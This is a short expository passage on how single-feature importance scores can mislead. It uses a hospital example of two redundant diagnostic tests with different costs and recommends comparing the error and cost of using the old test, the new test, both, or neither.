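Scores for single features can mislead the hospital in the other direction too. Suppose the new test and an older one costing 50 euros carry the same information. Neither lowers the error once the other is in the table, so neither is essential. The new test would therefore look worthless as an addition, but replacing the old test with it would save 20 euros per patient. The hospital should compare the error and cost of four options: the old test, the new one, both and neither.
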